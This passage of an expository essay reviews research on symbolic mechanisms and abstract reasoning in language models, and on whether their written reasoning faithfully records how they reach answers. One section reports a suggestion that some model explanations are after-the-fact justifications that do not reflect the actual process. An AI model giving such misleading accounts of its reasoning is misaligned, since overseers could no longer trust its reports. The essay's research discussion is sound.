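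The marking was so strict that a panel could count as wrong because an object was rotated by 45°, although no rule in RAVEN governs rotation. Urgun and Arı rated the reasoning as sound in 29% of GPT-4.1-Mini's wrong answers. They also assigned each visual feature to a separate copy of the model, much like the separate prompts that helped GPT-4. This raised Llama-3.3's accuracy from 32.6% to 41.3% but slightly lowered GPT-4.1-Mini's.

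### Symbols inside the network

A language model has no designated place for a rule, but it may develop something similar in training. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for this in Llama3-70B. They gave the model groups of three arbitrary words in the pattern ABA, such as "cup, lamp, cup", or ABB, such as "cup, lamp, lamp", and had it complete a new group. It succeeded 95% of the time.

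They traced the work to three sets of attention heads, which are components that pass information between positions in the text:

1. Symbol abstraction heads compare the words in a group and mark each one by its role, A or B.
2. Symbolic induction heads use the earlier groups to predict which role comes next.
3. Retrieval heads find the word that has this role in the new group.

Yang and colleagues tested the first two kinds of head with pairs of prompts in which the same word ends each example but plays role A in one prompt and role B in the other. Copying the heads' output from one prompt into the other shifted the model's answer towards the first prompt's rule. Switching off the most important heads of any of the three kinds quickly brought the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas switching off less important heads in the same layers had a similar effect only when almost all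 of them were off.

This resembles the use of variables in a symbolic rule, with two limitations. First, the heads' output still carries some information about the particular words, so the symbols are only approximate. Second, the task only requires the model to notice which words are the same. That is enough for constant rules and much of distribute three, where GPT-4 did well, but arithmetic also requires operations on the values.

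Pinier and colleagues tested eight open models on completing longer patterns such as ABCDDCBA. Sequences with the same pattern had similar internal representations even when the words differed, most clearly in the middle layers. Patterns that the models represented similarly also tended to produce similar brain activity in 24 people, recorded over the front of the head (a correlation of 0.61). Neither finding shows that the models use these representations to get the answer, or that people reason in the same way.

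The cause of such mechanisms is relevant to the whole debate about separating perception from reasoning. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. To detect a symbol, they computed the average difference between a network's internal states for the two patterns and added it to the state for a new example. If the network had a general representation of the rule, its answer should change to the one the other rule would give.

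With a vocabulary of 50 words, this never worked at the point where the network had learned the task. With 100 words it worked 5% of the time, and with 500 or more it almost always worked. Training on ten rules instead of two raised the rate for 100 words from 5% to 95%. The architecture mattered much less. Even a plain network without attention heads reached 100% with a large vocabulary, though it took about twice as many training steps to learn the task.

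RAVEN's type, size and colour have between five and ten values each, far fewer than the 50 words in the smallest vocabulary tested with these patterns. Networks trained on RAVEN may therefore generalise poorly partly because their data are too uniform, not just because they lack a symbolic backend. This is a conjecture, since patterns of words are much simpler than matrices and the variety needed depends on the task. In a second task, where the networks had to recall which attribute went with which name, a similar test worked 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five and almost always with larger ones. Li and Webb's networks also reproduced only the first of the three stages found in Llama3-70B and applied the rule differently.

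The flipping experiment also bears on transparency, because changing a named quantity inside a monolithic network produced the expected change in the answer, which correctability requires. But the researchers knew in advance which two rules to look for and used 1,000 examples of each to find the difference. In PrAE, nobody has to search for the size entry because its place is set by design. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) also repeats a warning from earlier work that an intervention can change a model's behaviour but not work the same way when the input format changes.

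### Written reasoning as a record

A reasoning model also produces text that looks like a record of how it solved the puzzle. This text is easier to read than PrAE's tables of probabilities, line by line at least, and it can show a reader who knows the rules where the reasoning went wrong. In one of Haznitrama and colleagues' text puzzles, GPT-5 wrote that the third column needed six vowels and gave "aeiOuEsTH", which has six, but the puzzle required five lowercase vowels and four capital letters.

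It is harder to establish whether the text is faithful. Unlike PrAE's backend, a language model still has access to the whole puzzle when it writes its answer and can choose a candidate for reasons its text leaves out.

In Urgun and Arı's study, better explanations did not go with more accurate answers. They scored each model's written reasoning from 0 to 10. Llama-3.3 averaged 8.3 and solved 32.6% of the puzzles, while GPT-4.1-Mini averaged 3.1 and solved 46.9%. Using a separate copy of the model for each feature raised GPT-4.1-Mini's reasoning score to 9.7, but its accuracy fell to 45.1%. Urgun and Arı suggest that some of the explanations may be justifications produced after the fact. The scores do not establish this, because a model may also faithfully follow a detailed but mistaken argument. Still, the results show that a thorough explanation is not a reason to trust an answer more.

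However, when Haznitrama and colleagues turned off reasoning in four models, accuracy on the multiple-choice text puzzles rose significantly. The reasoning must therefore have influenced the answers, even if it made them worse.

A person can correct such a text, but the effect is less predictable than that of correcting a backend's record. If a model writes that the eighth panel of the running example has three figures, and a person changes this to two and lets the model continue, it should answer three instead of four. But it might repeat the old answer, reread the panel from the prompt or switch to another rule, and nothing in its design prevents this. Researchers could measure how well the text serves as a record by making similar edits in many puzzles and counting how often the answer changes as it should.

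Hersche and colleagues propose having ARLC carry out or check individual steps of a language model's reasoning. A reader could then rely on the arithmetic in those steps, but not on the language model's reasons for choosing them.
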